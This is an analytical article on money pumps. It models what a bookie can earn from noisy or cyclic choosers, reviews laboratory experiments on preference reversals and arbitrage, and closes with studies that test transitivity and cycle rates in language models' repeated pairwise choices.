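The same function appears in ordinary pricing problems, which differ from the bookie's mainly in that the seller doesn't get the goods back. In the opening example of *Efficient Estimation of Structural Models via Sieves* (2022), a monopolist sells to customers with logit noise in their tastes, and the best price takes this form. *Pricing under a multinomial logit model with non linear network effects* (2020) uses the function for a firm with several products, and finds that they should all have the same price if customers are equally sensitive to each product's price.

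### What errors alone are worth

Over a full lap, a chooser with a fixed ranking gains as much on some swaps as they lose on others, because they end with the item they started with. So m is zero, and the bookie earns at most s · W(1/e), or 0.278s, per offer. At that maximum, the chooser accepts 22% of offers, a lap takes about 13.8 offers, and the average fee is 1.278s. If the noise consists of errors, the chooser loses an average of 1.278s per accepted swap, since the items themselves bring no net gain.

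The bookie can earn the same best income, 0.278s per offer, by trading one item back and forth, because the value of the two swaps also cancels out. The income therefore comes from the chooser's errors, not from a cycle. Beth, who values the lottery ticket at 55 and has a noise scale of 1.35, paid the experimenter about 0.20 per offer at prices of 55.50 and 54.50. The best prices, 56.73 and 53.27, would have earned 0.38.

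A cleverer order of offers doesn't help the bookie in the long run. Each fee is the value of the swap plus a surcharge x. The surcharge brings in an average of x/(1 + exp(x/s)) per offer, which is at most about 0.278s. The values of the accepted swaps add up to the difference in value between the last item held and the first. Over 1,000 offers in any order, the bookie can therefore expect at most about 278s plus the difference in value between the best and worst items.

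The limit depends on the shape of the noise. It is 0.15 standard deviations of the noise in a comparison when the noise is logit, and would be 0.17 if the noise were normal. There is no limit for a trembler like Cate, who accepts a fee of any size 40.8% of the time.

### When the offers cost too much

Suppose each offer costs the bookie 5 cents, whether or not the chooser accepts it. The cost doesn't change which fees maximise profit per offer, but it affects whether trading is worthwhile.

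| Noise scale s | Average fee | Income per offer | Profit per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 6.4 cents | 1.4 cents | −3.6 cents |
| $0.10 | 12.8 cents | 2.8 cents | −2.2 cents |
| $0.18 | 23.0 cents | 5.0 cents | 0 |
| $0.50 | 63.9 cents | 13.9 cents | 8.9 cents |
| $1.00 | $1.28 | 27.8 cents | 22.8 cents |

The bookie breaks even when s is about 3.6 times the cost of an offer. If s is smaller, the chooser's errors are too small to cover the cost of the offers needed to exploit them. If s is larger, the chooser steadily loses money despite having a perfectly consistent ranking.

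With s at $0.10, an average lap earns the bookie 38 cents and costs 69 cents. But about 18% of laps finish within seven offers and make a profit, so a bookie who got lucky in the first few laps might think the scheme worked.

A bookie who has plenty of time but only one chooser might prefer to maximise profit per lap. The best surcharge is then s ln(s/c), where c is the cost of an offer. With s at $1, the surcharge rises from $1.28 to $3.00, a swap takes 21 offers instead of 4.6, and the profit per lap rises from $3.15 to $5.84. The break-even point stays the same, so waiting longer for each swap doesn't make an unprofitable chooser profitable.

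### When the preferences really are cyclic

If the chooser prefers each item to the one before it all the way around the circle, m is positive. A chooser without noise accepts any fee just below what the swap is worth, so the bookie earns m per offer. The table shows what happens as noise increases for a chooser with an m of $1.

| Noise scale s | Income if m were 0 | Income with m at $1 |
|---|---|---|
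| 0 | 0 | $1.00 |
| $0.10 | $0.03 | $0.70 |
| $0.25 | $0.07 | $0.55 |
| $0.50 | $0.14 | $0.50 |
| $1.00 | $0.28 | $0.57 |
| $2.00 | $0.56 | $0.81 |
| $4.00 | $1.11 | $1.35 |

A little noise helps the chooser. They sometimes refuse a swap that is worth slightly more than the fee, so the bookie has to charge less or make more offers. But with more noise they also accept fees that are far too high, and the bookie's income rises again. Income is lowest when s is m/2, where it is exactly m/2. Noise can therefore halve what a bookie earns from a cyclic chooser but can't reduce it further. Once s is more than 2.7 times m, the noisy chooser pays more than one without noise.

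That discount can still stop the bookie when costs are high. If each offer costs 5 cents and there is no noise, the bookie profits from a cyclic chooser whenever m exceeds 5 cents. With s at 10 cents, m has to exceed 8.1 cents.

The middle column of the table is the baseline for any claim that a bookie has exploited a cycle. Suppose a chooser has logit noise and, two-thirds of the time, picks each item over the next one in the circle. Each swap is worth 0.69s to the chooser, and the bookie earns 0.463s per offer. The bookie could earn more than half of that from someone with the same noise and no cycle. The calculation assumes that repeated answers are independent, so it doesn't apply to someone like Jim's adviser if her ranking stays the same for several offers.

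Repeating refused offers can also catch a cyclic chooser who looks ahead. Gustafsson describes a version with no noise and at most three offers, in which only the swap back to A carries a fee. The chooser knows all this in advance. They have no reason to refuse the final offer, whichever swap it is. If they accept the first offer, they hold C. Refusing the second would then leave them with B, while accepting it leads to A minus the fee, which they prefer. If they refuse the first offer, the remaining two take them to B. So they accept all three and pay for an item they could have kept. Gustafsson points out a weakness in this argument: the chooser has to trust their own future rationality even after making an irrational choice. He therefore relies on a different pump that avoids this problem.

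### What weakens the pump further

The best fees may be impractical because the bookie would have to pay the chooser to make one of the swaps. Suppose A, B and C are worth 2s, s and 0. The bookie would charge 2.28s for swapping C for B and the same for swapping B for A, but would pay the chooser 0.72s for swapping A for C. A bookie unwilling to pay could offer that last swap free and raise the other two fees slightly, which would still earn 0.26s per offer.

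Charging the same fee for every swap earns the bookie much less. The best uniform fee is 1.12s, which brings in only 0.12s per offer. About 24 of the 28 offers in an average lap are needed to get the chooser to take C instead of A. Reversing the direction earns more, 0.17s per offer, because it replaces one very bad swap with two moderately bad ones. With separate fees, the direction makes no difference to income, just as logit cycles are equally common in both directions.

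Inertia also protects the chooser. Suppose they swap only when the gain, after the fee and including any error, seems to be more than k. This has the same effect on the bookie as reducing m by k. If k equals s and the chooser has a fixed ranking, the bookie earns at most 0.12s per offer. With s at $1 and k at $2, that maximum falls to 4.7 cents, just below the 5-cent cost of an offer. However, inertia also makes the chooser miss some good swaps.

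Chance errors also lose the chooser less money if they stick to a refusal. If they reconsider a repeated offer only one time in ten and otherwise repeat their previous answer, a bookie who keeps the same circle and fees earns at most 0.036s per offer. A commenter in the forum discussion *Circular preferences don't lead to getting money pumped* suspects that people often have cyclic preferences about things like flats and cars, but are protected in practice by high transaction costs and by sticking to decisions they have made. The commenter gives no data, but the formula suggests that modest transaction costs and a modest tendency to stick to decisions could be enough to protect them.

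### Finding a chooser and learning the prices

So far the bookie has known everything about the chooser. Turocy (2005), in the preliminary draft *A Stronger Case for Transitive Preferences*, argues that assuming such knowledge leaves a serious gap in the usual money-pump argument. The right sequence of offers is unlikely to arise by chance, and an exploiter can arrange it only after discovering that the chooser is intransitive. He thinks the exploiter may need an implausible amount of information.

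The search can be expensive. Suppose one chooser in 20 has a real cycle in which each swap is worth 20 cents, and the others are indifferent between the three items. Everyone has a noise scale of 10 cents, and each question or offer costs the bookie 5 cents. The best fee for a cyclic chooser is 20 cents, which earns the bookie a profit of 5 cents per offer. The same fee loses 2.6 cents per offer with an indifferent chooser.

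If the bookie asks everyone the three questions once, only 13% of the people whose answers form a cycle are really cyclic. Making each of these people the same number of offers loses the bookie about 1.7 cents per offer. If the bookie asks them the questions again and keeps only those who repeat the same cycle, 44% are really cyclic and the average profit is 0.7 cents per offer. But finding each person who repeats the cycle costs about $3.60 in questions, which takes nearly 500 offers to recover. The bookie would do better to keep trading only with people who accept the first few paid swaps, though those trial offers also cost money.

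The bookie also has to learn what each swap is worth to the chooser. If the fee is near the point where the chooser accepts half the time, about 60 offers will estimate a swap's value to within half of s, with 95% confidence. With a fixed ranking, the values of two swaps determine the third, so the bookie needs about 120 offers in total. Overcharging by s on every swap cuts the bookie's income by about a quarter, while undercharging by s cuts it by more than half.

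Dai, Lin and Slivkins (2026), in *The Power of Two Choices in Dynamic Pricing*, study a similar problem for a seller who sees only whether each customer buys. They measure regret, the revenue the seller loses by not knowing in advance how demand depends on price. With T customers and no assumptions about the distribution of their values, regret in the worst case grows in proportion to T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. For distributions with a monotone hazard rate, which include logit noise, it grows only with the square root of T. If the constant were 1, learning would cost about 10 sales' worth of income over 100 offers (10%) and about 100 over 10,000 (1%). The loss therefore matters most to a bookie who can make only a few offers.

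Their main result is that the seller can learn faster by offering two options. Suppose the bookie offers a swap for 60 cents, or a 50% chance of it for 20 cents. Someone who cares only about average gains will choose the half chance if the swap is worth between 40 and 80 cents to them. The bookie learns more from this choice than from a yes or no. With no assumptions about the distribution, worst-case regret then grows with the square root of T. With a monotone hazard rate, it grows only with the cube root of T, or about 22 over 10,000 customers if the constant is again 1. Dai and his co-authors assume that each customer appears once and doesn't think about later prices, but a chooser who meets the same bookie thousands of times might notice what is happening.

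Turocy also asks whether intransitive choices could have some benefit that makes up for the risk. In his model, a chooser repeatedly picks one of two randomly selected goods and wants a certain long-run mix of them. He proves that cyclic choices bring no benefit in this model, because the chooser can achieve any of the same mixes by switching at random between transitive rankings. But switching isn't necessarily safer, since a bookie can also profit from a chooser who draws a new ranking before every offer.

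### Fees too small to charge

The classic pump also needs a fee small enough for the chooser to accept. The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* points out that there may be a smallest possible payment. If that is a cent, someone who prefers each item to the last by less than the value of a cent will go round the circle for free but never pay. The bookie could instead ask for a tiny chance of a larger payment, but the post argues that there may be a smallest possible probability too. It concludes that this person is almost indistinguishable from someone who is indifferent.

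Noise weakens this protection very slightly. With a noise scale of 0.2 cents, someone indifferent between the items would accept a one-cent fee about 0.7% of the time. The bookie would earn less than a hundredth of a cent per offer on average, so almost any cost would make the scheme unprofitable.

Gustafsson's argument doesn't require the chooser to lose money, only to end up with something worse in a way they care about. He also doesn't assume that money pumps are likely or profitable. In his view, whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on the situations they happen to face. High costs, inertia and ignorance on the bookie's part can protect someone's money, but they don't count against his argument that cyclic preferences are irrational.

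### Transitive choices that a bookie can still exploit

A chooser whose choices have no noise can rank the items consistently and still be vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose the chooser would pay up to $1 for a instead of b and $1 for b instead of c, but only 50 cents for a instead of c. These could be the preferences of someone like Tversky's car buyer, who finds each small improvement worth its price but would not pay the total for all of them. The chooser always picks a over b, b over c and a over c, so the choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity (WST).

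The chooser starts with c, pays the bookie almost $1 to trade it for b, and pays almost $1 more to trade b for a. The bookie then pays the chooser slightly more than 50 cents to trade a for c. The chooser now has c again and has lost nearly $1.50. A bookie who never pays out can't complete this cycle, because the chooser won't give up a for c without compensation.

The forum post *Money pumping* proves that someone with complete and consistent preferences is open to a repeatable money pump only if those preferences are intransitive. This chooser's ranking of the three items is transitive, but the result applies to preferences over everything that changes hands, including money. Those preferences are intransitive here, because the chooser considers c just as good as a with 50 cents less, and also just as good as b with $1 less, which is as good as a with $2 less.

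Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, explain what full protection requires for a consumer who buys goods at changing prices. An arbitrageur supplies the same purchases but buys the goods when they are cheaper. The arbitrageur can't make money if and only if some utility function explains every purchase as maximising utility minus the money spent. This condition is stricter than the one economists normally use to test for consistent preferences.

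They also prove that the most an arbitrageur can extract equals the smallest amount of utility, measured in money, that the consumer could have wasted. Beth's noisy choices illustrate this. Suppose the price of a ticket is equally likely to be 55.50 or 54.50 each day, and she buys 40.8% of the time at the higher price and 59.2% at the lower price. The arbitrageur can buy tickets on cheap days when she doesn't want one and sell them to her on expensive days when she does, making 0.20 per day on average. Beth also wastes an average of 0.20 per day, because 40.8% of the time she makes a mistake that costs her 0.50. Lanier and colleagues show that, in the long run, an arbitrageur who knows only how often each price and each purchase occurs can earn as much as one who foresees every price and purchase. The information problem is therefore less severe once there is enough data, though the arbitrageur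 still has to learn those frequencies.

### What a failure of SST tells the bookie

If the same amount of logit noise affects every pair, the choice probabilities determine each swap's value as a multiple of s. If there is a majority cycle, all three swaps in one direction then have positive value, so the bookie can charge for each. If strong stochastic transitivity (SST) fails without a majority cycle, the bookie has to pay the chooser to make one swap but can recover more than that on the others. With s at $1, the chooser with gaps of $1, $1 and 50 cents picks a over b and b over c 73% of the time, and a over c 62% of the time. These probabilities satisfy WST but not SST. The bookie's best income is 40 cents per offer, compared with 28 cents from noise alone.

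Satisfying SST doesn't protect the chooser either. If a is worth $3 more than c in a direct comparison, instead of 50 cents, SST holds. But the bookie can now reverse the circle, paying the chooser $1 to move from a to b and $1 to move from b to c, then charging $3 to return to a, for a profit of $1. To limit the bookie to the income from noise, the gap between a and c must equal the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c.

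The same probabilities can come from a chooser whose gaps add up but whose noise differs between pairs. Suppose a, b and c are worth $2, $1 and $0, and the noise scale is $1 for neighbouring items but $4 for a and c, perhaps because they are hard to compare. This chooser picks a over b and b over c 73% of the time, and a over c 62% of the time. He and Natenzon's model lets noise vary between pairs, but the scale for a and c can't exceed the sum of the other two, which rules out this example. The example fits what Si calls a weak utility model, which places fewer restrictions on how difficult each comparison can be.

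Any income the bookie gets from varying noise would disappear if the errors did. In this case, though, the errors are worth more than the gaps were. By trading a and c back and forth, the bookie could earn up to 0.278 × $4, or $1.11 per offer.

An experiment by Tversky and Russo, which He and Natenzon describe, shows how unequal noise can mislead a bookie. Prison inmates in Michigan saw pairs of rectangles and had to pick the larger one in each pair. One of three rectangles was slightly larger than the other two, which had equal areas. Inmates picked it 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. When the other two were paired, they picked each equally often. These choices violate SST, but the areas give a bookie nothing to exploit. If larger areas were worth more money, a bookie who assumed equal noise in every pair would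 wrongly expect to gain about 1.03s per lap from cyclic preferences.

Changing the fee can distinguish between the two explanations. In the first example, where the gap between a and c is 50 cents and the noise scale s is $1, the chooser has an 8% chance of paying $3 to swap c for a. In the second, where the gap is $2 and s is $4, the chance is 44%. If each chooser gets ten such offers, the second has an 89% chance of accepting at least three, while the first has a 4% chance.

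The bookie should also check that the probabilities belong to one person. In an example Si takes from Clithero's snack experiment, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. These pooled figures violate SST. But they would arise if 58% of people ranked KitKat first and fruit snacks last, 3% ranked KitKat first and M&M's last, 23% ranked fruit snacks first and M&M's last, and 16% ranked fruit snacks first and KitKat last. If each person followed their ranking without error and valued the snacks consistently in money, the bookie could sell each of them at most two upgrades and then exploit them no further.

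## Preference reversals under arbitrage in the laboratory

Some experimenters have run money pumps on real people, usually by exploiting an inconsistency called preference reversal, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic documented in 1971. A typical experiment uses two bets, such as a safe bet with an 80% chance of £12 and a long shot with a 25% chance of £50. Many people choose the safe bet over the long shot but put a higher price on the long shot when they value each bet separately. The opposite inconsistency is much rarer. Preference reversal is a conflict between choices and prices, unlike the conflict between choices seen with Tversky's gambles.

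In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) found that reversals remained strong when people had real money at stake. They had expected the reversals to disappear, or at least become much weaker. Their paid subjects priced the long shot higher about 70% of the time when they chose the safe bet, but priced the safe bet higher only about 13% of the time when they chose the long shot.

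Experiments usually obtain the prices with a selling procedure devised by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, as Collins and James (2015) note. The subject names the lowest price at which they would sell the bet, and the experimenter draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least that high, the subject sells at the offer; otherwise they play the bet. Subjects do best by naming what the bet is worth to them, because a higher price could make them miss a good offer and a lower one could make them sell for too little.

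### Why 70% against 13% is a poor test of noise

Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, shows that noise can easily produce differences like those in Grether and Plott's figures, even though they look too lopsided to be random. If people price the long shot higher 82% of the time, whichever bet they choose, then 82% of those who choose the safe bet will reverse, compared with 18% of those who choose the long shot.

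Excluding ties, Grether and Plott's paid subjects priced the long shot higher 82% of the time. They reversed after 69 of 95 safe choices (73%) and 22 of 167 long-shot choices (13%). Overall, 35% of their answers were reversals, compared with the 41% expected if choices and prices were unrelated. With payment, the reversal rate among safe choices rose, which made the effect look stronger, but Braga points out that reversals after safe choices fell slightly as a share of all answers.

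It is more informative to compare how often subjects favor the safe bet when choosing and when pricing. Grether and Plott's paid subjects chose it 36% of the time but priced it higher only 18% of the time. A noise model has to explain that gap of 18 percentage points.

Braga tried to explain preference reversals with random preferences like Amy's, where a person draws a new attitude to risk for every choice and every price. Suppose someone values the safe bet at £1 and the long shot at £2 half the time, and at £3 and £4 the other half. They always choose the long shot, but because the two prices come from separate draws, a quarter of the time they price the safe bet at £3 and the long shot at £2.

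This example gives a gap in the wrong direction. Other combinations of preferences reverse it, and some reproduce Grether and Plott's paid results exactly, but they require very odd preferences. When Braga drew attitudes to risk from a bell-shaped distribution and used typical pairs of bets, the gap stayed below 10 points unless people chose the safe bet at least three-quarters of the time. Braga concluded that there was no evidence so far that random preferences could explain reversals, but allowed that some other reasonable distribution might do better.

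### Errors around a stable preference

The other possibility is that people have stable preferences but make mistakes. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2013), in *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, call this noisy maximisation. Their model has three parameters: the share of people who really prefer the safe bet, the error rate in choices, and the error rate in ranking the bets by price.

The model can't fit every pattern. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, which used hypothetical bets, people chose the safe bet 51% of the time but priced it higher only 12% of the time. No values of the three numbers reproduce those results, and the best fit is bad enough to reject the model.

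Berg and colleagues suspected that playing the bets might matter even without payment, because people could use the outcomes to keep score. They compared a group that answered hypothetical questions with a group that saw the bets played but received only a fixed fee.

| Group | Answers | Usual reversals | Opposite reversals | Noisy maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical bets | 134 | 46 | 9 | Rejected |
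| Bets played, no payment for outcomes | 141 | 35 | 20 | Not rejected |

Both groups produced 55 reversals, so playing the bets didn't make people more consistent. It only made the two directions of reversal more equal. The split of 35 to 20 is still uneven, and the model can still account for it partly because it allows different error rates for choices and prices.

If noise causes reversals, they should become rarer when people have a stronger preference for one bet. Berg and colleagues tested this by paying people in points, which counted towards the chance of winning a money prize. They gave people a reason to avoid or seek risk by changing how points affected that chance. Among paid subjects, the reversal rate was 16% for those with a reason to avoid risk and 37% for those with a reason to seek it, about the same as for those with no reason to do either. The results therefore only partly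 support the noise explanation.

Noisy maximisation also fits Grether and Plott's paid data exactly, but this is little evidence for the model, which has three adjustable parameters and only three independent proportions to fit. The fit implies that 12% of subjects truly preferred the safe bet, and that people made errors in 32% of choices but only 8% of price rankings. If so, most people who chose the safe bet did so by mistake and actually preferred the long shot. Repeating the choice would test this, since someone with a 32% error rate has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the same mistake eight times in a row.

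### Repeating both the choices and the prices

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, repeated the questions with 184 people, using the £12 and £50 bets described above. Each person chose between the two bets eight times and priced each bet four times. They also chose four times between each bet and each of several sure amounts, from £4 to £11. The researchers spread out the repetitions and mixed them with other questions.

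Judged by their median prices, 117 people reversed in the usual direction and only one in the opposite direction. Of the 117, 102 chose the safe bet all eight times, so they weren't choosing it by mistake a third of the time. Accidental pricing errors are also a poor explanation, because taking the median of four prices should remove many of them. Of the 102, 85 priced the long shot above £12, which is more than the safe bet could pay.

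Loomes and Pogrebna used choices between bets and sure amounts to estimate the sure amount at which each person would choose the bet half the time. These estimates were very different from the average prices people gave.

| Bet | Average value from choices | Average value from pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of £12 | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| 25% chance of £50 | £6.55 | £18.32 |

With the values from choices, only 13 people reversed, 12 of them in the usual direction. In an earlier experiment with 101 people and a slightly different pair of bets, 10 reversed, 9 of them in the usual direction. Most people's choices were consistent with weak stochastic transitivity (WST). Loomes had helped propose that cyclic choices explain preference reversals, but these results suggest that cycles account for only a small part of the effect. Most of it comes from people valuing the long shot differently when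 they have to name a price.

Repeating each choice also guards against a problem raised by Sopher and Gigliotti, that unequal noise can make choices look systematically cyclic when each is made only once. In Loomes and Pogrebna's example, 100 people value two bets equally but are less sure of the long shot's value than of the other bet's. If the sure amount is slightly more than the bets are worth to them, 12 or 13 people will cycle in the direction of the usual reversal and only two or three in the opposite direction.

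The difference between choosing and pricing limits what a bookie could earn. Someone who prices the long shot at £18.32 may not buy it for slightly less, because buying at a fixed price means choosing between the bet and the money. When the alternative was £11 for certain, people chose the long shot only 15% of the time. If they treat purchases like these choices, the bookie will rarely sell it for £18.

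The few people whose choices did reverse in the usual direction valued the long shot at most £2 above the safe bet. A bookie could earn that difference by selling them the long shot, swapping it for the safe bet and buying the safe bet back, and might also charge for the swap. But £2 over three offers is only 67p per offer, and the bookie could earn the same from someone with a consistent ranking and a noise scale of £2.40.

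### Holding people to their prices

An experimenter can make much more by requiring people to trade at the prices they have already named. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, did this with people who showed preference reversals. In each cycle, the subject buys the long shot at the price they named for it, swaps it for the safe bet, which they said they prefer, and sells the safe bet back at the lower price they named for it. They end up with neither bet and have lost the difference between the two prices. At the average prices in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, one cycle would cost the subject £9.45.

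Reversals disappeared after an average of 1.71 arbitrage transactions. Only one subject needed three, and nobody needed more.

These losses don't prove that the reversals were systematic. A noisy chooser can refuse a bookie's next offer, but Chu and Chu's subjects had to trade on answers they had already given. Someone who had accidentally named one wrong price would have lost money in the same way as someone who always overpriced the long shot.

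The average of 1.71 cycles doesn't prove that people learned either. Suppose people reverse at random 42% of the time, never learn, and keep trading until they first give consistent answers. Those who reverse at least once will also average 1.71 cycles. A 42% reversal rate isn't unusual, since Lichtenstein and Slovic found 46% in their first experiment. But about one in six of those who reverse would need at least three cycles, and only one of Chu and Chu's subjects did, which is some evidence of learning.

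People's choices on new bets provide better evidence. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) explain in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that people who had lost money on one set of bets learned to avoid the same losses on another. Without learning, random reversals would have continued at the same rate.

Later experiments suggest that people learned to value long shots less. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found in 2003 that the effect of arbitrage carried over to hypothetical questions about experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, where nobody could lose money. People corrected their answers mainly by lowering their values for the long shots. In 2007, Cherry and Shogren found similar effects when they only explained money pumps with hypothetical examples. They also found that people who had been through a real or hypothetical pump put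 lower values on other low-probability lotteries. Lowering values makes sense if the original prices were too high, as Loomes and Pogrebna's results suggest, but it could also make people undervalue long shots that are worth buying.

### Market experience without a pump

Loomes and colleagues doubt that these lessons have much to do with ordinary markets. In Chu and Chu's experiment, people saw a clear loss within minutes of the answers that caused it. Outside the laboratory, such obvious money pumps are mostly confidence tricks, and people probably avoid them with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email. These rules can protect people's money even if their choices and prices remain inconsistent.

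To study more ordinary experience, Loomes and his colleagues ran repeated markets in which nobody exploited inconsistent answers. People usually ask more to sell something than they would pay to buy it. This difference shrank as participants gained experience, but preference reversals did not decline in the same way.

An earlier experiment by Cox and Grether had found fewer reversals in repeated auctions, but the auction rule may explain part of the decline. In a second-price selling auction, the person who asks for the least sells at the second-lowest asking price. With more than three people, that price is lower than the typical asking price. If people treat it as a clue to what the bet is worth, they will ask for less next time. They have more room to lower their price for the long shot, because its large prize allows a wider range of plausible values. Reversals can then become rarer even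 if nobody has worked out what the bets are worth to them.

In an experiment by Braga and Starmer, the pattern of preference reversals varied with the auction rule. Subjects took part in five auctions for each bet and then chose between the bets. After second-price auctions, the usual reversal appeared 16 times and the opposite one 15 times in 87 sets of answers. After auctions that set the price near the highest amount anyone asked, the usual reversal appeared 30 times and the opposite one seven times in 86 sets. Braga found that noisy maximisation could explain the first set of results but not the second. One would expect this difference if people adjusted their prices towards the market price.

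In *Market Experience Eliminates Some Anomalies—and Creates New Ones*, Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that most of the original anomalies disappeared with market experience, but new ones appeared as the rounds continued. They suggested there might be a "just enough" amount of experience, beyond which more could make people less consistent. Someone who had learned to avoid one money pump might therefore become vulnerable to another.

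The experiments suggest that a bookie can exploit systematic reversals for a short time, especially if people have to honour the prices they name. At £9.45 a cycle, 1.71 cycles would bring in about £16 from each person. That has to cover the cost of finding people who reverse, and later cycles would probably earn less as people lowered their prices for the long shot. Chu and Chu's subjects also had unusually good conditions for learning. A trader who bought and sold weeks apart might exploit people for longer, because they would find it harder to connect the loss with the prices that caused it.

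## Repeated choices by language models

Language models are easier to test than people. Tversky had to take steps to stop people from remembering their earlier answers. A researcher can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, and its earlier answers can't affect later ones unless they are in the prompt. But its choices can depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as which option comes first, and these can produce cycles of their own.

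### Tversky's gambles again

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on Tversky-style gambles. Five were base models, trained only to predict text, and five were chat or "instruct" models, trained further to follow instructions. The gambles came in five sets of five, and three of the sets were based on Tversky's. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and in six formats, such as fractions or percentages, with ten random seeds for each combination. This gave 60,000 choices in total, or 20 from each model for each pair in each format, the same number per pair as Tversky collected from each participant.

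Weak stochastic transitivity (WST) and the mixture of rankings were both tested for every combination of language model, gamble set and format. Each test used a Bayes factor, which compares how well a restricted model predicts the data with how well an unrestricted one does. Of the 600 Bayes factors, only 11 gave substantial evidence against a transitivity model, ten against the mixture and one against WST. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The format also mattered, as six of the failures occurred when the chances were percentages and the prizes had dollar signs.

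The base models may have seemed more rational only because their choices were more random. A model that always answered "Gamble 1" would choose each gamble in exactly ten of the 20 choices, because each gamble comes first half the time. Those frequencies are in the middle of the region that a mixture of rankings allows. That region contains only about 5% of all possible sets of probabilities for five gambles, so the Bayes factor would favour the mixture by nearly 20 to 1. The Bayes factor for WST would be about 1, which is no evidence either way. Song and colleagues did find that the mixture was consistently the best model for the base versions. The chat and instruct models may have failed more often because they had preferences strong enough to test.

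### One noisy utility for each outcome

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested a much wider range of preferences. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. They used both option orders and asked each prompt ten times at a sampling temperature of 1. They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome's utility has an average μ and its own spread σ:

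P(a,b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula fitted larger models' choices better. Larger models also showed fewer cycles, and for the largest ones, less than 1% of randomly chosen triples were cyclic. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop coherent value systems as they get larger.

However, the larger models were also more decisive, which alone would reduce cycles. A trembler with a fixed ranking and an error rate of e produces a cycle in a fraction e(1 − e) of passes, which is 9% when e is 10% and about 1% when e is 1%. So the fall in cycles doesn't show that the larger models' underlying rankings were more transitive. But the low rate is evidence against widespread cyclic preferences in those models, since a decisive chooser with cyclic preferences would produce a cycle on nearly every pass.

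Other researchers have reused the method. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied it to education scenarios and also counted cycles in random triples. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used a version in which every item has the same spread. It related one of its coherence statistics to "Dutch-booking rates", meaning how often a bookie could lock in a sure profit, but a coherence statistic alone can't measure how much the bookie would make.

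With equal spreads, this is a fixed-ranking model and must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity (SST), but with separate spreads it can violate SST. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with spreads of 0.5 for A and B and 3 for C. The model then chooses A over B 92% of the time, B over C 63% and A over C 74%. SST would require A over C at least 92% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity (WST) always holds in Mazeika's model, including in this example, because the model chooses the item with the higher average utility more than half the time.

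### Why a cycle rate needs a null

A cycle rate is hard to interpret without knowing what rate noise alone would produce. For example, Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models which of two films they preferred, using 200 films and 20,000 comparisons per model. Among triples of films for which they had all three comparisons, 3.8% to 12.7% were cyclic, depending on the model.

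A logit chooser with a fixed ranking and gaps of s between neighbouring items produces a rate of exactly 12.7%, as calculated earlier, so that rate alone is not good evidence of cyclic preferences. Jee and Shaw also deliberately compared many films of similar strength, where cycles are most common. The same model could have a much lower rate with a list of masterpieces and flops.

They therefore compared the observed rates with two null models, both using the same pairs of films and the same number of comparisons for each pair. In the first, every answer was a coin toss, which made 25% of the triples cyclic. This is a very weak test, since almost any consistent preference would produce fewer cycles. The second was a Bradley–Terry model fitted to each language model's own choices, which kept the estimated differences between films and added logit noise. It produced cycles in 16.1% to 19.9%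 of triples. All eight language models had fewer cycles than their own Bradley–Terry null, so their cycle rates provide no evidence against a single noisy ranking.

Sampling noise did not necessarily cause the cycles. Jee and Shaw set the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all of the randomness in sampling. When they repeated comparisons, the models gave the same answer at least 96% of the time on average, and three models never changed an answer in 400 calls. Those three should have produced almost no cycles if they had been following a fixed ranking, yet at least 3.8% of their triples were cyclic. The order of the options, which Jee and Shaw randomised for each query, may have produced these cycles, or the models may really have some cyclic preferences. Such preferences would be more useful to a bookie than random cycles, because a model that always repeats its answers would also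 keep accepting the same swaps, as long as its preferences stayed cyclic when the question about films became an offer with a fee.

### Seven models and 50 items

Chawla and colleagues looked for inconsistencies that a single noisy ranking can't explain. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, and the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life, and they decided which of two people a runaway car should hit. The people in the last task were characters from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. Each model compared every pair several times in both orders and with four wordings, two of which also gave it a role, such as a professional comedian.

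Their main measure is the SST deficit. They rank the items by how often each wins against the others, then take every triple in that order. If a ranks above b and b above c, the deficit is the amount by which P(a,c) falls short of the larger of P(a,b) and P(b,c), or zero if it doesn't fall short. For example, if P(a,b) is 0.6, P(b,c) is 0.8 and P(a,c) is 0.7, the deficit is 0.1. They average this over all 19,600 triples.

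Even a chooser that satisfies SST will have a positive deficit in a finite sample. Suppose a model is indifferent between all the items and makes 80 choices for each pair. The true deficit is zero, but the estimated probabilities vary enough to give an average deficit of about 0.047. Chawla and colleagues therefore fit a curve that predicts the probability of choosing one item over another from the difference between the two items' overall win rates. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls, so it isn't limited to logit or normal noise. They use the curve to simulate 1,000 data sets with the same number of choices and check how often the simulated deficit is at least as large as the observed one.

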